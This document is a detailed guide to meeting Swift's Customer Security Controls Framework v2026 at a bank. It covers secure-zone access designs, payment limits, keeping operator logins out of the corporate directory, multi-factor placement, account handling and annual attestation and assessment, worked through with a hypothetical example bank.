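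Control 1.3 therefore covers the virtualisation platform. Bottomline advises its clients to protect virtual machines at least as well as physical ones, and Securitm's text of control 2.6 requires a bank to secure sessions on the hypervisor's management console. A bank that uses a cloud provider leaves part of this protection to the provider. AWS says the system beneath its newer servers prohibits administrative access, which rules out tampering by its own staff. But the bank's cloud administrators still control its account, so the bank has to restrict them as it would restrict hypervisor administrators on its own premises.

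The bank must also remove unneeded functions from the machines inside the secure zone. According to Bottomline, v2026 extends this requirement to two features built into Windows, PowerShell and Windows Management Instrumentation. Administrators use both to run commands on many machines at once, and intruders like being able to do the same without malware.

### Three ways in for operators

IBM lists three ways for operators to reach its Swift software, and Securitm's text of control 1.5A gives the same three for customer connectors. These ways differ mainly in what an intruder can do after taking control of an operator's ordinary PC.

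A dedicated PC is a separate machine that the operator uses inside the secure zone. An intruder on her ordinary PC has no network route to the messaging interface. He can still read her email, learn which payments are due and send her a plausible false instruction. If she uses the same password on both machines, he may learn it, but he can't reach the dedicated PC to use it. To send a payment himself, he has to get into the room where that PC is kept or infect something she carries between the two machines, such as a USB stick.

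With a jump server, an operator doesn't need a second PC for Swift. The server runs the Swift screens inside the secure zone and sends her PC a picture of them, while her PC sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. An intruder on her PC can watch the picture and record the keystrokes. A one-time code stops him from logging in later with a recorded password, but he can wait until she has logged in and then use her session himself. Encrypting the connection does not help, because he controls the PC at one end of it.

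His session is still limited. He can press the buttons she can press, but he can't easily run his own programs on the Swift server if the bank has disabled file transfer and the shared clipboard. Swift asks the bank to remove unnecessary software from the jump server, restrict email on it and log what happens there. It also asks for separate jump servers for administrators and payment staff, because an intruder who broke out of a payment clerk's session on a shared machine could wait there for an administrator. A bank that wants only one jump server can instead give administrators temporary access, with each session approved and recorded.

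AWS presents its Session Manager service as a replacement for the jump server. An administrator opens a command line on the Swift server through AWS's website, and the bank has no extra machine to patch. But the entry point is now the AWS login, and the bank has to guard that login as it would have guarded the jump server.

The third option is to use a browser on the ordinary PC to connect to a web server in the zone. An intruder on the PC can copy the token that keeps the operator logged in, or change the account number in a payment after she has typed it and show her the original. He can also send malformed requests to the web server in search of a flaw, which he could not do if the PC showed only a picture of a screen. Swift and IBM therefore forbid administering the operating system this way and call for multi-factor authentication. IBM also wants internet access on the PCs disabled or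 confined to a remote desktop or a virtual machine.

Once the operator has logged in, the jump server and the browser are about equally useful to a thief who only wants to send payments. The jump server does make the Swift server harder to attack, and control of that server let the thieves at Bangladesh Bank hide the transfers. Of these arrangements, only dedicated PCs take the ordinary PC out of the path. They take up desk space, need extra hardware, and are awkward for anyone who works from home.

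Staff who work remotely first connect to the bank's network through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel, and then use the same route as everyone else. Under control 1.5A, the bank has to assess the extra risk and might give remote staff their own jump server.

### Limits on a genuine login

Swift warns in control 2.6 that misuse is harder to spot in an operator's session than in traffic between applications. Operators click in different orders and make mistakes, so their sessions vary more than a program's traffic, which is much the same every day. The control calls for sessions to lock after a period of inactivity, which gives an intruder less time to take one over. The bank also has to limit what a legitimate session can do.

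Control 5.1 requires different people to enter and approve payments. In Securitm's text, it also separates application administrators from security officers, and network administrators from operating-system administrators. IBM's *Logical access control* adds that only people with a continuing need to enter the zone should have an account there. These rules work well against a dishonest employee, who needs a colleague's help, but less well against an outsider who has spread through the office network, because he can take over both colleagues' PCs without their knowledge.

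Control 2.9 limits the payments themselves. Securitm's text lists four kinds of measure, and a bank may use one or several:

- The bank restricts sending and approving outside business hours.
- It sets limits on amounts, by region or by correspondent bank for example, and holds larger payments for a separate approval.
- It reconciles its records with confirmations and end-of-day statements from the banks that hold its accounts.
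- It checks centrally for odd patterns, such as an unusual beneficiary or a gap in the numbering of sessions.

A limit on hours might have caught the Bangladesh Bank thieves' weekend orders. But thieves who know about such a limit will work on a weekday, and Swift warns that they can hide false messages among normal traffic. Limits on amounts are harder to get around. A thief can split a large transfer into small ones to stay under a limit on each transfer, but if the bank also caps the daily total, the small transfers still count toward that cap.

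Reconciliation catches almost any theft eventually, but often after the money has gone. It also needs records the thief can't alter, unlike the printouts at Bangladesh Bank. Swift accepts a comparison with data from a secondary source, such as the daily reports it sends to banks. Bottomline says v2026 also allows data from Swift's Universal Confirmations service, which shows when each payment reached the recipient's account.

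The same reasoning applies to the limits. If they exist only as settings in the messaging interface, whoever controls that server can remove them. Swift's text allows the bank to perform these checks elsewhere, and the bank should put at least one of them where the Swift administrators can't reach it. Akram notes that Swift does not require any particular fraud-control product. An assessor will instead want to see how the bank sets its thresholds, who may change them and what staff did about past alerts.

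Two further controls address tampering on the server. Control 6.2 covers software integrity. A simple check compares the installed program files with known good copies. It would detect a change like the two-byte one at Bangladesh Bank if the thieves altered the file, but not if they altered only the copy running in memory. Control 6.3 covers the database. In Securitm's text, the bank turns on a function that attaches a checksum or signature to each record, and checks that transaction numbers have no gaps. A changed balance should then fail its checksum, and a deleted payment should leave a gap in the numbers.

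IBM's *Monitoring data integrity* describes a product that raises an alert when a record doesn't match its checksum or has none. An alert can have an innocent cause, such as a restored backup or maintenance done while the checks were off, so staff have to establish whether the data is valid. If it is, they rebuild the checksums. If somebody has falsified it, they drop the record and resend the payment.

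Such checks run on the machine they protect, so an intruder can disable them, as the thieves did at Bangladesh Bank. A bank should therefore copy logs and alerts out of the zone as they occur, so that an intruder who later disables the checks can't erase their earlier results.

### Why attention moved to the edges

Even if all of these controls work, a thief can still exploit the systems that send payments into the zone. At most large banks, an accounting or treasury system generates payments and passes them to the messaging interface, which accepts them because they come from the expected place. An intruder who can imitate that system, or change a file on its way, can insert a payment without any operator's login. This became the more attractive route as banks made the zone itself harder to enter. BDO makes a similar point, describing these connections as places where payment data leaves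 the most tightly controlled environment.

Control 2.4 covers the link between the zone and the "first hop", the first back-office application that exchanges data with it. The bank has to keep the data secret, detect changes and make each end prove its identity to the other. Securitm's text from v2022, when the control was still advisory, accepts several methods. With two-way TLS, both machines present certificates before exchanging data. Alternatively, both ends can share a secret key and attach to each message a check value that nobody can compute without the key. Unlike TLS, this also protects a message waiting in a queue.

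Many banks have a server between their back-office systems and the secure zone that queues messages or transfers files, which Swift calls a bridging server. It is a tempting target because payments from many systems pass through it. In v2022 of its controls framework, Swift already planned to make protecting bridging servers mandatory before turning to the back-office links.

Akram, in *SWIFT CSCF v2026 Control 2.4A*, and Bottomline agree on the main requirements of v2026. The bank must protect its bridging servers, the flows between them and the zone, and any new direct flow between the zone and a first hop. Protecting older direct flows remains advisory until v2028, a date Akram calls tentative. An old connection that runs through a bridging server is already in scope on the zone's side, so the common summary that v2026 covers only new connections slightly understates the requirements.

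Bottomline lists thirteen other mandatory controls that apply to bridging servers, including those on security updates, passwords and logging. usd AG's list for customer connectors has the same thirteen plus multi-factor authentication. If both lists are right, a bank must require a second factor from the administrators of a customer connector but not from those of a bridging server. An intruder could insert false payments on either, so a bank would be wise to require it on both. Bottomline also suggests putting the connector on a separate virtual network, or behind a firewall that accepts connections only from the expected devices.

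The delay until v2028 gives banks time to replace old systems that can't encrypt, but it protects the weakest links last. Until then, Swift suggests in its older text that banks use network restrictions to stop another machine from posing as the back-office host. These restrictions stop a crude imitation, but neither they nor encryption will stop an intruder on the host itself. A payment created inside the accounting system reaches the zone properly encrypted and authenticated, so only the limits on amounts and beneficiaries can stop it.

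### An example bank

Suppose a bank has twelve payment operators and four administrators, and runs its own messaging interface, communication interface and HSM. It has no payments zone, so it builds one for Swift alone. Eight operators enter payments and four approve them. The administrators are an application administrator, a security officer, a network administrator and an operating-system administrator, which satisfies control 5.1 but leaves little cover for holidays. When the application administrator is away, the security officer can't stand in, so the network or operating-system administrator gets temporary rights.

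The bank first considers having all twelve operators connect from their ordinary PCs through a jump server. If an intruder infects two of those PCs at random, he has a 48% chance of being able to both enter and approve payments, because 32 (8 × 4) of the 66 possible pairs include one person who enters payments and one who approves them. With three PCs the chance is 73%, and if he takes over the corporate directory he may well get all twelve.

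So the bank gives the approvers two shared, dedicated PCs inside the zone and the administrators another two. The eight who enter payments keep their ordinary PCs and use the jump server. An intruder in the office network can still enter a false payment but cannot approve it, however many ordinary PCs he controls. This setup requires four PCs and a locked room, and an administrator has to come in when something breaks at night.

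The firewall permits only these flows. The machine in the first column opens each connection, and the firewall lets the replies through.

| From | To | Purpose | Protocol and port | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight named PCs | Jump server | Entering payments | Remote desktop, TCP 3389 | TLS, multi-factor login |
| Bridging server | Messaging interface | Payments from the accounting system | Message queue, TCP 1414 | Two-way TLS, check value on each message |
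| Messaging interface | Bridging server | Confirmations and statements | Message queue, TCP 1414 | Two-way TLS, check value on each message |
| Communication interface | Swift's VPN device | Messages to and from Swift | Only the ports Swift specifies | Keys in the HSM, encrypted tunnel |
| Log server in the zone | Bank's monitoring team | Copies of logs and alerts | Syslog, TCP 6514 | TLS |
| Backup server in the zone | Bank's backup store | Backups | HTTPS, TCP 443 | Encryption before the data leaves |
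| Update server in the zone | Bank's software store | Collecting security updates | HTTPS, TCP 443 | TLS, signatures checked in the zone |
| Time server in the zone | Bank's main clock | Setting the time | NTP, UDP 123 | Authenticated time messages |

The zone has no route to the internet or to email. It also has no route to the corporate directory, because the bank checks logins inside the zone. The flows for software updates and clock time are not among the usual exceptions in Swift's guidelines, so the bank records why it needs them. The zone fetches the updates itself, because letting an outside server push software in would give that server control of the zone. Akram would also have the bank record whether each flow belongs to the live, backup or disaster-recovery environment. The standby site needs its own copy of the table.

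The bank also has an old treasury system that used to drop files straight into a folder on the messaging interface. Under v2026 the bank could leave that link unencrypted for now, but it routes the files through the bridging server instead, which removes a line from the table. The bank also encrypts the links between the bridging server and the two systems behind it, because a thief could insert a payment there even though those links don't cross the zone's boundary.

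Finally, the bank limits its payments. It sends them only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. on weekdays, holds any above $500,000 for a telephone check, and sends no more than $5 million a day. It asks the correspondent bank that holds its dollars to enforce the same daily limit. Every morning, someone outside the payments team downloads the account statement from the correspondent's website and compares it with the accounting system.

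An intruder's best target is now the accounting system. He can create payments there that look routine, keep each below $500,000 and let the bridging server deliver them. If the bank normally sends $3 million a day, he can take about $2 million before the ceiling stops him, and the morning's comparison may miss the theft because he has also falsified the accounting records. The bank can make this harder by having an approver confirm every payment to a new beneficiary against the customer's original instruction, but this would delay payments for some honest customers.

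## Keeping operator credentials out of the corporate directory

A bank can lose control of even a strict secure zone through its corporate directory. If login to the payment systems depends on that directory, anyone who controls the directory can create an operator account or take over an existing one, then enter the zone the same way staff do.

The firewall will not stop the attacker. It checks where a connection comes from and which port it uses, and his connection runs from an approved PC to the jump server like any operator's. The jump server passes his login to the directory, which confirms it, and the session opens.

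### What control of a directory gives an intruder

A server that belongs to a Microsoft Active Directory normally accepts the directory's administrators as its own. It also regularly applies settings and runs scripts from the directory. An intruder who controls the directory can therefore take over a Swift server that belongs to it without logging in as an operator, and then alter the server's payment records, as the thieves did at Bangladesh Bank.

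Payment roles may also come from the directory. Many applications look up a user's groups and grant the matching rights. If the messaging interface works this way, the intruder can add his own accounts to the groups that enter and approve payments. If the interface keeps its own list of roles, he has to take over the accounts of people who already have them. He is more likely to be noticed that way, because resetting an operator's password locks her out and she may report it. A new account attracts less attention, unless someone compares the list of accounts with the list of staff.

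### The guideline and the reasons for it

In its v2022 guidelines, Swift suggests that systems in the secure zone belong to their own directory rather than the corporate one. A bank may replace the guidelines with an equivalent. Securitm lists this wording under control 1.5A, which covers customer connectors, but AWS (2024) described the guidelines for controls 1.5A and 1.1 as the same.

The guideline also covers other services that check logins for the whole bank, such as RADIUS servers, which many VPNs and network devices use, and identity providers, which confirm a user's identity to web applications. If a bank takes its Swift server out of Active Directory but lets staff sign in through the corporate identity provider, an attacker who controls that provider could still log in as an operator.

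The storage guideline keeps the zone's passwords out of other systems, including hashed and encrypted copies. A directory stores a password as a hash, a scrambled form that a thief can copy and test guesses against on his own computer without triggering a lockout. In some Windows networks, he can log in with the hash itself. Encrypted passwords are also at risk because software that uses them needs the key, and an intruder who controls the software can usually get it.

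Intruders may have plenty of time to look for stored passwords. Swift has reported cases in which attackers were quietly present on customers' systems for more than 12 months before attempting a theft. A password that an administrator meant to keep in a shared folder for only a week could still be there when attackers search the folder.

### Five ways to check a login

The most direct way to follow the guideline is to run a small directory inside the zone. Administrators can then open and close each account in one place, and the same password rules apply to every machine. But the directory needs its own servers, updates and backups, and someone who knows how to run it. It also becomes the most valuable system in the zone, because an intruder who takes it over controls every machine joined to it.

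A bank can do without a directory and keep the accounts in the messaging interface and on each server. This suits a small zone, but the number of accounts grows with each machine. The example bank's planned zone has seven servers and four dedicated PCs, if each listed function has its own machine, so the operating-system administrator may need eleven accounts. He will be tempted to use one password for all of them. An intruder who learned it on the least important server could then use it on the messaging interface.

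A third option is for the bank to use the directory of another secure zone with similar controls. The bank avoids running an extra directory, but the shared directory's administrators can make themselves Swift operators, so the bank has to vet and monitor them accordingly. The Swift zone's security also depends on the weakest machine in the other zone, because an intruder who breaks into that machine may be able to reach the directory.

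The corporate directory can also screen operators before they reach the zone. They first log in to a gateway with their corporate accounts, and the gateway relays them to the zone, where a separate system checks a second login. The firewall then has to accept connections only from the gateway, not from every operator's PC. But the firewall's log shows only the gateway's address, so the gateway has to record which operator made each connection. According to Securitm's text, such a server should preserve this traceability. The gateway also must not handle the second password. If operators typed both passwords into a page on the gateway, an intruder who controlled it could collect the password for the zone.

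The remaining option is to let the corporate directory make the final decision and add other protections. Swift suggests this only for institutions with a mature security programme. The protections it lists include strong controls on privileged accounts, read-only access where feasible, detailed logging and central monitoring. Most of these limit what an intruder can do or help the bank notice him, but don't stop him from logging in.

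The same text says that if the zone depends on shared functions such as directories, a compromise of those functions must not compromise the Swift systems. The bank could meet this condition by requiring a second factor that it checks inside the zone, but the directory could then do little more than rule people out. Placing a read-only copy of the corporate directory in the zone would not help, because the copy would include any accounts the intruder had created.

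### Which way the trust runs

In what Microsoft calls a trust, one directory accepts logins that another has checked. Access runs in the opposite direction to the trust, so if the zone's directory trusts the corporate one, corporate accounts can log in to the zone.

| Trust | Who can log in where | What an intruder in the corporate directory gains |
|---|---|---|
| None | Each account works only on its own side | No login to the zone |
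| Corporate directory trusts the zone's | Zone accounts can use corporate systems | No login to the zone through the trust |
| Zone's directory trusts the corporate one | Corporate accounts can use zone systems | The login of any corporate user with rights in the zone |
| Each trusts the other | Both of the above | The same |

Swift's text gives "one-way trust relationships" as an example of a compensating control but does not specify the direction. A bank could therefore claim to follow the suggestion while letting corporate accounts log in to the Swift systems, which would also let in an intruder who controls the corporate directory. This direction is also the more convenient one, because staff can use the accounts they already have. Limiting the trust to a few named corporate accounts adds little protection, because the intruder can take over those accounts.

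Even the safer direction has a weakness. If an administrator uses her zone login on a corporate server, an intruder there may be able to steal it and use it in the zone. The trust makes this mistake possible, so it is safe only if nobody uses zone accounts on ordinary corporate machines. Having no trust at all is simpler for a bank with a handful of operators.

A bank also has to check that its two directories are really separate. Active Directory groups related directories, called domains, into a forest. The domains in a forest trust each other by default, and the forest's top administrators can take control of any of them. A new Swift domain in the corporate forest would have its own name and accounts, but an attacker who took over the forest would control that domain too.

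### The example bank loses its corporate directory

According to BDO, Swift's plan for AI-driven threats includes an "assumed breach" approach, which means planning as though intruders are already inside. The example bank can plan for an intruder who has taken over an administrator account in its corporate directory.

All the bank's ordinary PCs belong to that directory, so he controls them. They include the PCs of the eight people who enter payments and those where the four approvers and four administrators read their email. Nobody has used the same password on both sides of the boundary. The jump server, the Swift servers and the dedicated PCs are outside the corporate directory in the first four designs in the table, but belong to it in the last.

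| Design | Zone logins he can take over through the directory | Payments through the operators' screens | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directory inside the zone | None of 16 | He can enter them but not approve them | Approval, server administration, the payment records |
| Accounts in the interface and on each server | None of 16 | The same | The same |
| Directory in another secure zone | None of 16, if it doesn't trust the corporate one | The same | The same, while the other zone is secure |
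| Corporate directory as a filter | None of 16, though he can pass the filter as anyone | The same, and he can lock out the people who enter payments | The same |
| Shared directory | All 16 | He can enter and approve them | Controls outside the directory's reach, such as the correspondent's daily limit |

Under every design, the attacker can enter payments through the sessions of the eight people who use ordinary PCs. With the separate login, he can't approve those payments, because the approvers use their zone passwords only on the dedicated PCs.

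The shared directory removes that protection. The intruder resets an approver's password, logs in to the jump server under her name and approves the payment there, without entering the locked room. Even if the bank set the messaging interface to accept approvals only from the dedicated PCs, the intruder could still reach those PCs, because they also belong to the corporate directory and collect their settings from it. The PCs open that connection themselves and the firewall has to allow it, so the intruder's changes can pass through.

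The intruder can still take only about $2 million a day, because the correspondent bank's daily limit still applies and nobody at the example bank can change it alone. He could take more by holding back genuine payments, but customers would soon complain. The limits set in the messaging interface no longer protect the bank, because he can log in as the interface's administrators and remove them.

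No design for operator logins protects the accounting system, which usually relies on the corporate directory. An attacker who controls that directory can still send false payments from the accounting system. The bank has to either move that system's administrators to a protected directory too or rely only on its payment limits and checks to guard against them. A separate directory for the secure zone still keeps the attacker out of the Swift server, so he can't delete the records of what he has sent.

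Keeping the credentials separate also makes recovery easier. When the bank discovers the intruder, it can block the eight ordinary PCs at the firewall and have staff enter urgent payments on the dedicated PCs, working from customers' original instructions. With a shared directory, it would have to stop sending payments until it had rebuilt the directory, because it could not tell which of the 16 logins were genuine.

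The best choice for this bank is probably a small zone directory for logging in to machines, with the messaging interface's own user list for entering and approving payments. The operating-system administrator then has one account instead of eleven. Someone who takes over the zone directory doesn't automatically get a payment login, although they could attack the server the interface runs on.

### Where the second factor belongs

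Control 4.2 calls for multi-factor authentication, so that a thief with one stolen factor, such as a password, can't get in. The second factor is usually something the operator has, such as a token that generates codes. Multi-factor authentication would seem to solve the problem of the shared directory, since an intruder who resets an operator's password still doesn't have the token.

That is true only if he can't also control the system that checks the tokens. In many organisations, the multi-factor server gets its list of users from the corporate directory, and its administrators log in with corporate accounts. The intruder can then register his own phone as an operator's second factor. Securitm's v2022 text warns that multi-factor systems are "significantly more exposed" if they keep credentials outside the zone, for example in an enterprise Active Directory, and recommends placing the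 system inside the zone if possible.

The server's location matters even for tokens that never connect to a network. A typical token and its server hold the same secret number, from which each computes the current code. Anyone who copies the secrets from the server can compute the codes without touching the tokens.

The bank also has to decide where to ask for the second factor. Swift requires at least one check on the way in. For people who work with payments, its text ranks the possible places from strongest to weakest:

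- at the Swift application itself, such as the messaging interface
- at the jump server
- at the login to a dedicated PC

A check at the application is strongest because it also stops an intruder who has reached the zone some other way. In the example bank, the messaging interface is also the only place where a single check covers all twelve people, because those who enter payments come through the jump server and the approvers don't. Operating-system administrators don't log in to the application for their work. Under Swift's text, they present the second factor at the jump server or the dedicated PC.

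Under Swift's text, a device used as the second factor must not be the one on which the operator types her password. If she types it on her office PC and the code generator is there too, an intruder on that PC would have both factors. A bank may combine the two factors on one device only if it assesses the risk and adds protection, such as a PIN or fingerprint to unlock the code generator and a rule that staff report a lost device immediately.

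Single sign-on needs similar care. Under the SAML standard, an identity provider checks the user and sends the application a signed statement that the user has logged in. Whoever controls the identity provider can sign such a statement for anyone. Even with single sign-on, Swift requires a second factor at login or later. If the identity provider also checks the second factor, an intruder who controls the provider can claim that the operator passed both checks, so the secure zone should check the second factor itself.

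### Scanners, password stores and backups

A separate directory gives little protection if another corporate system holds the secure zone's passwords or can change its servers. Swift asks banks to analyse the zone's connections to supporting systems and make sure those systems don't store zone credentials outside a secure zone. For each supporting system, the bank should find out which zone passwords it holds and whose accounts can administer it.

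The Secure Controls Framework's mapping links control 1.1 to a measure that gives an isolated network its own directory, name lookup, clock, asset inventory, antivirus and update services. Swift is less strict and allows secure zones to share such services with each other, so a bank with several zones can run one update server for all of them.

For the firewall's administrators, whose logins must not depend on the corporate directory, Swift's text suggests an authentication service in a secure zone.

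A vulnerability scanner is easier to overlook because it is a security tool. It often needs an administrator password to check which software a server runs, and it has to store that password. If the bank scans the zone from outside, the password sits in the corporate environment, contrary to the storage guideline. Simonnet noted that Swift acknowledges this arrangement, but he did not recommend it. Swift asks banks that share a scanner to monitor its credentials for use at an unexpected time or place. For example, a scanner account that normally logs in from one address on Sunday nights should trigger an alarm if it logs in from an office PC on a Wednesday. Monitoring may catch a thief, but only after he has logged in, whereas a scanner inside the zone keeps the password away from him.

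The example bank's zone fetches its own software updates. If a bank instead installs updates with a management tool outside the zone, and the tool's operators log in through the corporate directory, an intruder who controls the directory can use the tool to install their own software in the zone.

Control 5.4 covers passwords that people write down or save. In v2024 its title was "Password repository protection", according to Fluid Attacks, a security company. Securitm's v2022 text requires these passwords to be stored in a protected place, physical or digital, that only people who need access can reach. If staff open a corporate password manager with their corporate login, an intruder who controls the directory can open it too. The bank can instead run a separate password manager inside the zone or, for a few rarely used passwords, keep them in sealed envelopes in a safe.

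Backups are the only exception to the storage guideline, and control 2.5A adds some protection for them. Securitm's text lists backups and credentials among the data that a bank must protect outside the zone and encrypt in transit. A backup of the zone's directory contains a hash of every password in it. Encryption protects those hashes only if the key is stored elsewhere, because the administrator of a corporate backup server that holds both the files and the key can recover the whole directory.

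The example bank encrypts its backups before they leave the zone, so the key can stay inside, with a copy of the key in a safe. The bank also has to protect copies that people don't usually think of as backups, such as a copy of the directory server's virtual disk. The hypervisor's administrator can copy that disk, so they should also log in through a system in a secure zone.

### What banks do in practice

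Published evidence on this point is thin, and most of it comes from companies that sell products or advice. Ampcus Cyber's *SWIFT CSCF v2026*, a vendor's guide, describes a model that it says many institutions adopt, with one zone for Swift, another for payment card data and a third for shared services, including logins and monitoring. This is a version of the directory in another secure zone, and it would let a bank protect one directory well rather than spread its effort over two or three. But the guide gives no figures and names no banks. The model also meets Swift's guideline only if the shared-services zone has controls similar to those of the Swift zone, and a directory that every office PC logs in to would in effect still be the corporate directory.

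IBM's deployment guide says only that a small number of authorised users should have access to the zone, and does not discuss which directory should hold their accounts.

To separate the Swift zone from general IT services, AWS relies on the dedicated cloud account it recommends for the zone. It also suggests managing that account within a larger group of accounts, using a tool that centralises identity and access management. If a bank connects that tool to its corporate directory, control of the Swift servers again depends on the directory. To prevent this, the bank would need a separate set of identities for the Swift account and equally strict protection for whoever administers the group.

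Simonnet's tests are closer to direct evidence, because he saw clients' systems. The lack of clear procedures for admitting testers suggests that some banks had built the boundary before working out how to handle exceptions to it. He did not report how many of the banks ran a separate directory. These sources are not enough to estimate how common each of the five designs is, or how often a bank with a separate directory undermines it with a shared scanner or password manager.

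### Joining, changing jobs and leaving

Separate accounts create extra work, which can go wrong. When an employee leaves, the HR system typically closes her corporate account, which locks her out of everything that relies on the corporate directory. Her account in the secure zone stays open unless someone remembers to close it too.

Securitm's text of control 5.1 limits operators' permanent rights to what they need for routine work. The bank must promptly remove rights when someone leaves or changes jobs, and review all accounts at least once a year. The signs of failure in the table are suggested ways to check each step.

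| Event | What the bank should do | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | Open the account after a request that someone has confirmed in person | An account with no matching person on the approved list |
| Changing jobs | Remove the old rights before adding the new ones | One person who can both enter and approve payments |
| Covering for a colleague | Grant extra rights with an end date | Temporary rights still active after the colleague's return |
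| Leaving | Close the zone account, collect the token, change any shared passwords | A login after the person's last day |
| Emergency | Record who opened the emergency account and why, then change its password | A login with no incident on record, or an old password that still works |

An intruder who controls the corporate directory can still get an operator account by requesting one. Suppose the example bank's security officer creates operator accounts when the head of payments asks for them by email. The intruder can get into the head of payments' mailbox and send the request himself. He can also write from an operator's mailbox, claiming that she has lost her token. The security officer should therefore confirm each request face to face, or by calling a number she already has on paper.

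Swift's yearly review is too slow to be the main safeguard. If someone leaves the day after a review and the bank fails to close their account, the account can stay open for almost a year. With 16 people, the bank can compare the zone accounts with the staff list in a few minutes each month. The comparison must include software accounts, such as the backup system's, because an intruder may choose an account that nobody uses in person.

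Suppliers' engineers are harder to track, since the bank may not hear when one of them changes employer. Swift's rules on review and removal also cover accounts delegated to suppliers. The bank can give these accounts an expiry date and make the supplier ask for each renewal.

Temporary rights deserve particular attention around public holidays. Swift has noted that attackers often strike then, when more people hold rights they don't normally have and fewer people are at work to notice. It is safer to have the system end these rights on a set date than to rely on a calendar reminder to remove them.

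### Emergency access

A payment server may fail when nobody with the rights to fix it is available. Swift asks for a written procedure for using privileged accounts in such cases. The bank must control access to these emergency accounts, log every use so that it can trace who was responsible, and change the password afterwards. Frequent use is a warning sign even when every use is logged, because it means that staff lack the rights they need for ordinary work or that the bank has too few administrators.

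AWS recommends going further and keeping people off the Swift servers except in emergencies. An automated process builds each server from an approved template, and staff replace a faulty server instead of logging in to repair it. This leaves fewer passwords to steal and makes almost any human login a reason to investigate. But if developers manage the template through their corporate accounts, an intruder in the corporate directory can change the servers by changing the template, and monitoring for human logins will not detect him.

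The emergency account also has to work when the corporate directory doesn't. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's systems so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them, can shut down the directory and every password manager that depends on it. The example bank therefore keeps the emergency password and the token in separate sealed envelopes, each in its own safe, and different people hold the keys to each safe. Twice a year, two of the keyholders open the envelopes, log in with the corporate network disconnected, and replace the password.

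## Attesting compliance and having it assessed

Each year a bank must declare to Swift how far it complies with the CSCF, and an assessor who does not run the controls must check them first. The bank files this declaration, called an attestation, in an online application named KYC Security Attestation (KYC-SA). KYC stands for "know your customer", the duty of banks to find out whom they are dealing with. Swift usually leaves the examination of the bank's systems to the assessor, so the reliability of an attestation depends on how well the assessor does this work.

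### One yearly cycle

Swift published v2026 in July 2025, and the example bank has to attest against it between July and December 2026. In the year before that window opens, the bank compares the new text with its own systems, rechecks its architecture type and makes any needed changes, such as moving the treasury system's files to the bridging server. The assessor then tests the controls, and the bank fixes what it can before it submits its attestation. Swift issues the next version when the window opens, so in the second half of each year the bank's staff finish work on one version while planning for the next.

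Swift's *Submit KYC-Security Attestation* requires a bank to renew its attestation at least once a year, by 31 December, and a new user to attest before it goes live on the network.

In KYC-SA the bank gives its level of compliance with each applicable control. According to Swift's *Customer Security Programme*, if the bank does not yet meet a control, it enters a date by which it will comply and updates the attestation once it does. It must also name the firm or internal department that carried out the assessment.

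An assessment in August is much more useful than one in December. If the assessor finds in August that corporate accounts can log in to the secure zone, the bank has four months to plan a change to its live payment systems, test it and have the assessor look again. A bank that learns this in December has to rush the change through just before the holidays or declare that it does not comply.

### Who may assess a bank

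Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk among three "lines of defence". The first runs the systems and their controls, the second consists of the risk and compliance departments, and the third is internal audit. Swift places the chief information security officer in the first line. Swift's *Perform an Independent Assessment* allows a bank to use assessors from its risk office, internal audit, a team set up for the purpose or an outside firm, or to combine its own staff with outsiders. Swift treats these options as equally valid, provided nobody assesses their own work or controls they helped to design.

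At the example bank, the operating-system administrator can't assess the directory he set up, and the security officer can't assess the accounts she creates. An internal auditor can assess both if she didn't help choose the design, even though she also works for the bank. An auditor would find it hard to fail the head of IT's systems if her promotion depended on him, and an older Swift page, *Independent assessment*, also advised banks to give assessors and control owners separate reporting lines.

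The lead assessor needs a professional certification, such as CISA for information systems auditors, and the team needs experience of assessing security against a recognised standard. EY describes the criteria more strictly, saying that the experience must be from the past 12 months and that everyone on the team must be certified. It also reports that many organisations can't meet the criteria internally, because their risk and audit staff have never assessed a Swift system or lack the certificates. EY sells external assessments, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the conclusion is plausible for a small bank, whose internal auditor may know far more about lending than about directories.

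External firms have their own conflicts of interest. BDO, for example, advertises both implementing the controls and assessing them. Swift's rule stops a consultant from assessing a zone he designed, but a firm could try to satisfy it by sending a colleague from another team. That colleague would still know that a bad result would embarrass the firm and annoy a client. A bank that wants a frank assessment should hire a different firm from the one that built its zone.

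### When earlier work counts

An assessor may rely on last year's assessment if she agrees to do so, the bank's Swift systems have not changed significantly, and the new version of the CSCF has no new or changed requirements that the earlier assessment did not cover. She may not do this two years in a row, so if she relies in 2026 on work from 2025, the bank needs a full assessment in 2027. Under an earlier version of the rule, an assessment was valid for two years from the date of its report, so a report issued in October could have supported three attestations.

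BDO applies the conditions to each control separately. On that reading, the example bank could reuse last year's finding on its secure zone but would need a new assessment of the links to its back office, because control 2.4 became mandatory in v2026. If the bank had replaced its directory in the spring, it could not reuse the old finding on logins either.

BDO also accepts reports that auditors wrote for other purposes, such as a SOC 2 report on a service company's controls, if the scope covers the Swift controls and the period under review ended no more than 18 months before the bank attests. In BDO's example, a bank attests on 24 December 2026 and relies on a report for the period to 30 June 2025. Even a careful report would then describe logins as they were almost a year and a half earlier. Scope is also easy to misjudge, because a valid certificate for a provider's data centre may have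 no bearing on who can log in to the messaging interface.

### Testing the example bank's logins

Swift offers assessors a workshop on how to verify evidence for each type of infrastructure. The tests that follow illustrate this for the example bank and are not Swift's own list. The bank uses a small directory inside the zone for machine logins and the messaging interface's own user list for payments. It claims that nobody can use a corporate account to log in to its Swift systems.

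Before the visit, the assessor and the bank agree on the schedule, scope and interviews, a step that IT Governance, another assessment firm, includes in its service. She also reads the network diagram, the list of machines, the firewall rules and the procedure for opening accounts. These documents show what the bank meant to build, but they may be out of date. For example, a contractor may have linked the two directories after the diagram was drawn.

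She then asks the hypervisor's administrator to list every virtual machine on the zone's network while she watches, and compares that list with the bank's list of seven servers. An eighth machine, such as an old reporting server that nobody switched off, would be a finding in itself, and she would have to check its logins too.

The zone has seven servers and four dedicated PCs, few enough for her to look at all of them. She checks which directory each one belongs to. She then checks which system verifies passwords for the messaging interface, because some software can use its own list and an outside directory at the same time, and an installer may have left the outside directory enabled. She also checks where the multi-factor server gets its users and who can administer it.

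To check the bank's claim that there are no trust relationships, she takes the list of trusts from both directories. If she finds one, she checks its direction. She also confirms that the zone's directory has its own forest and is not a domain in the corporate forest.

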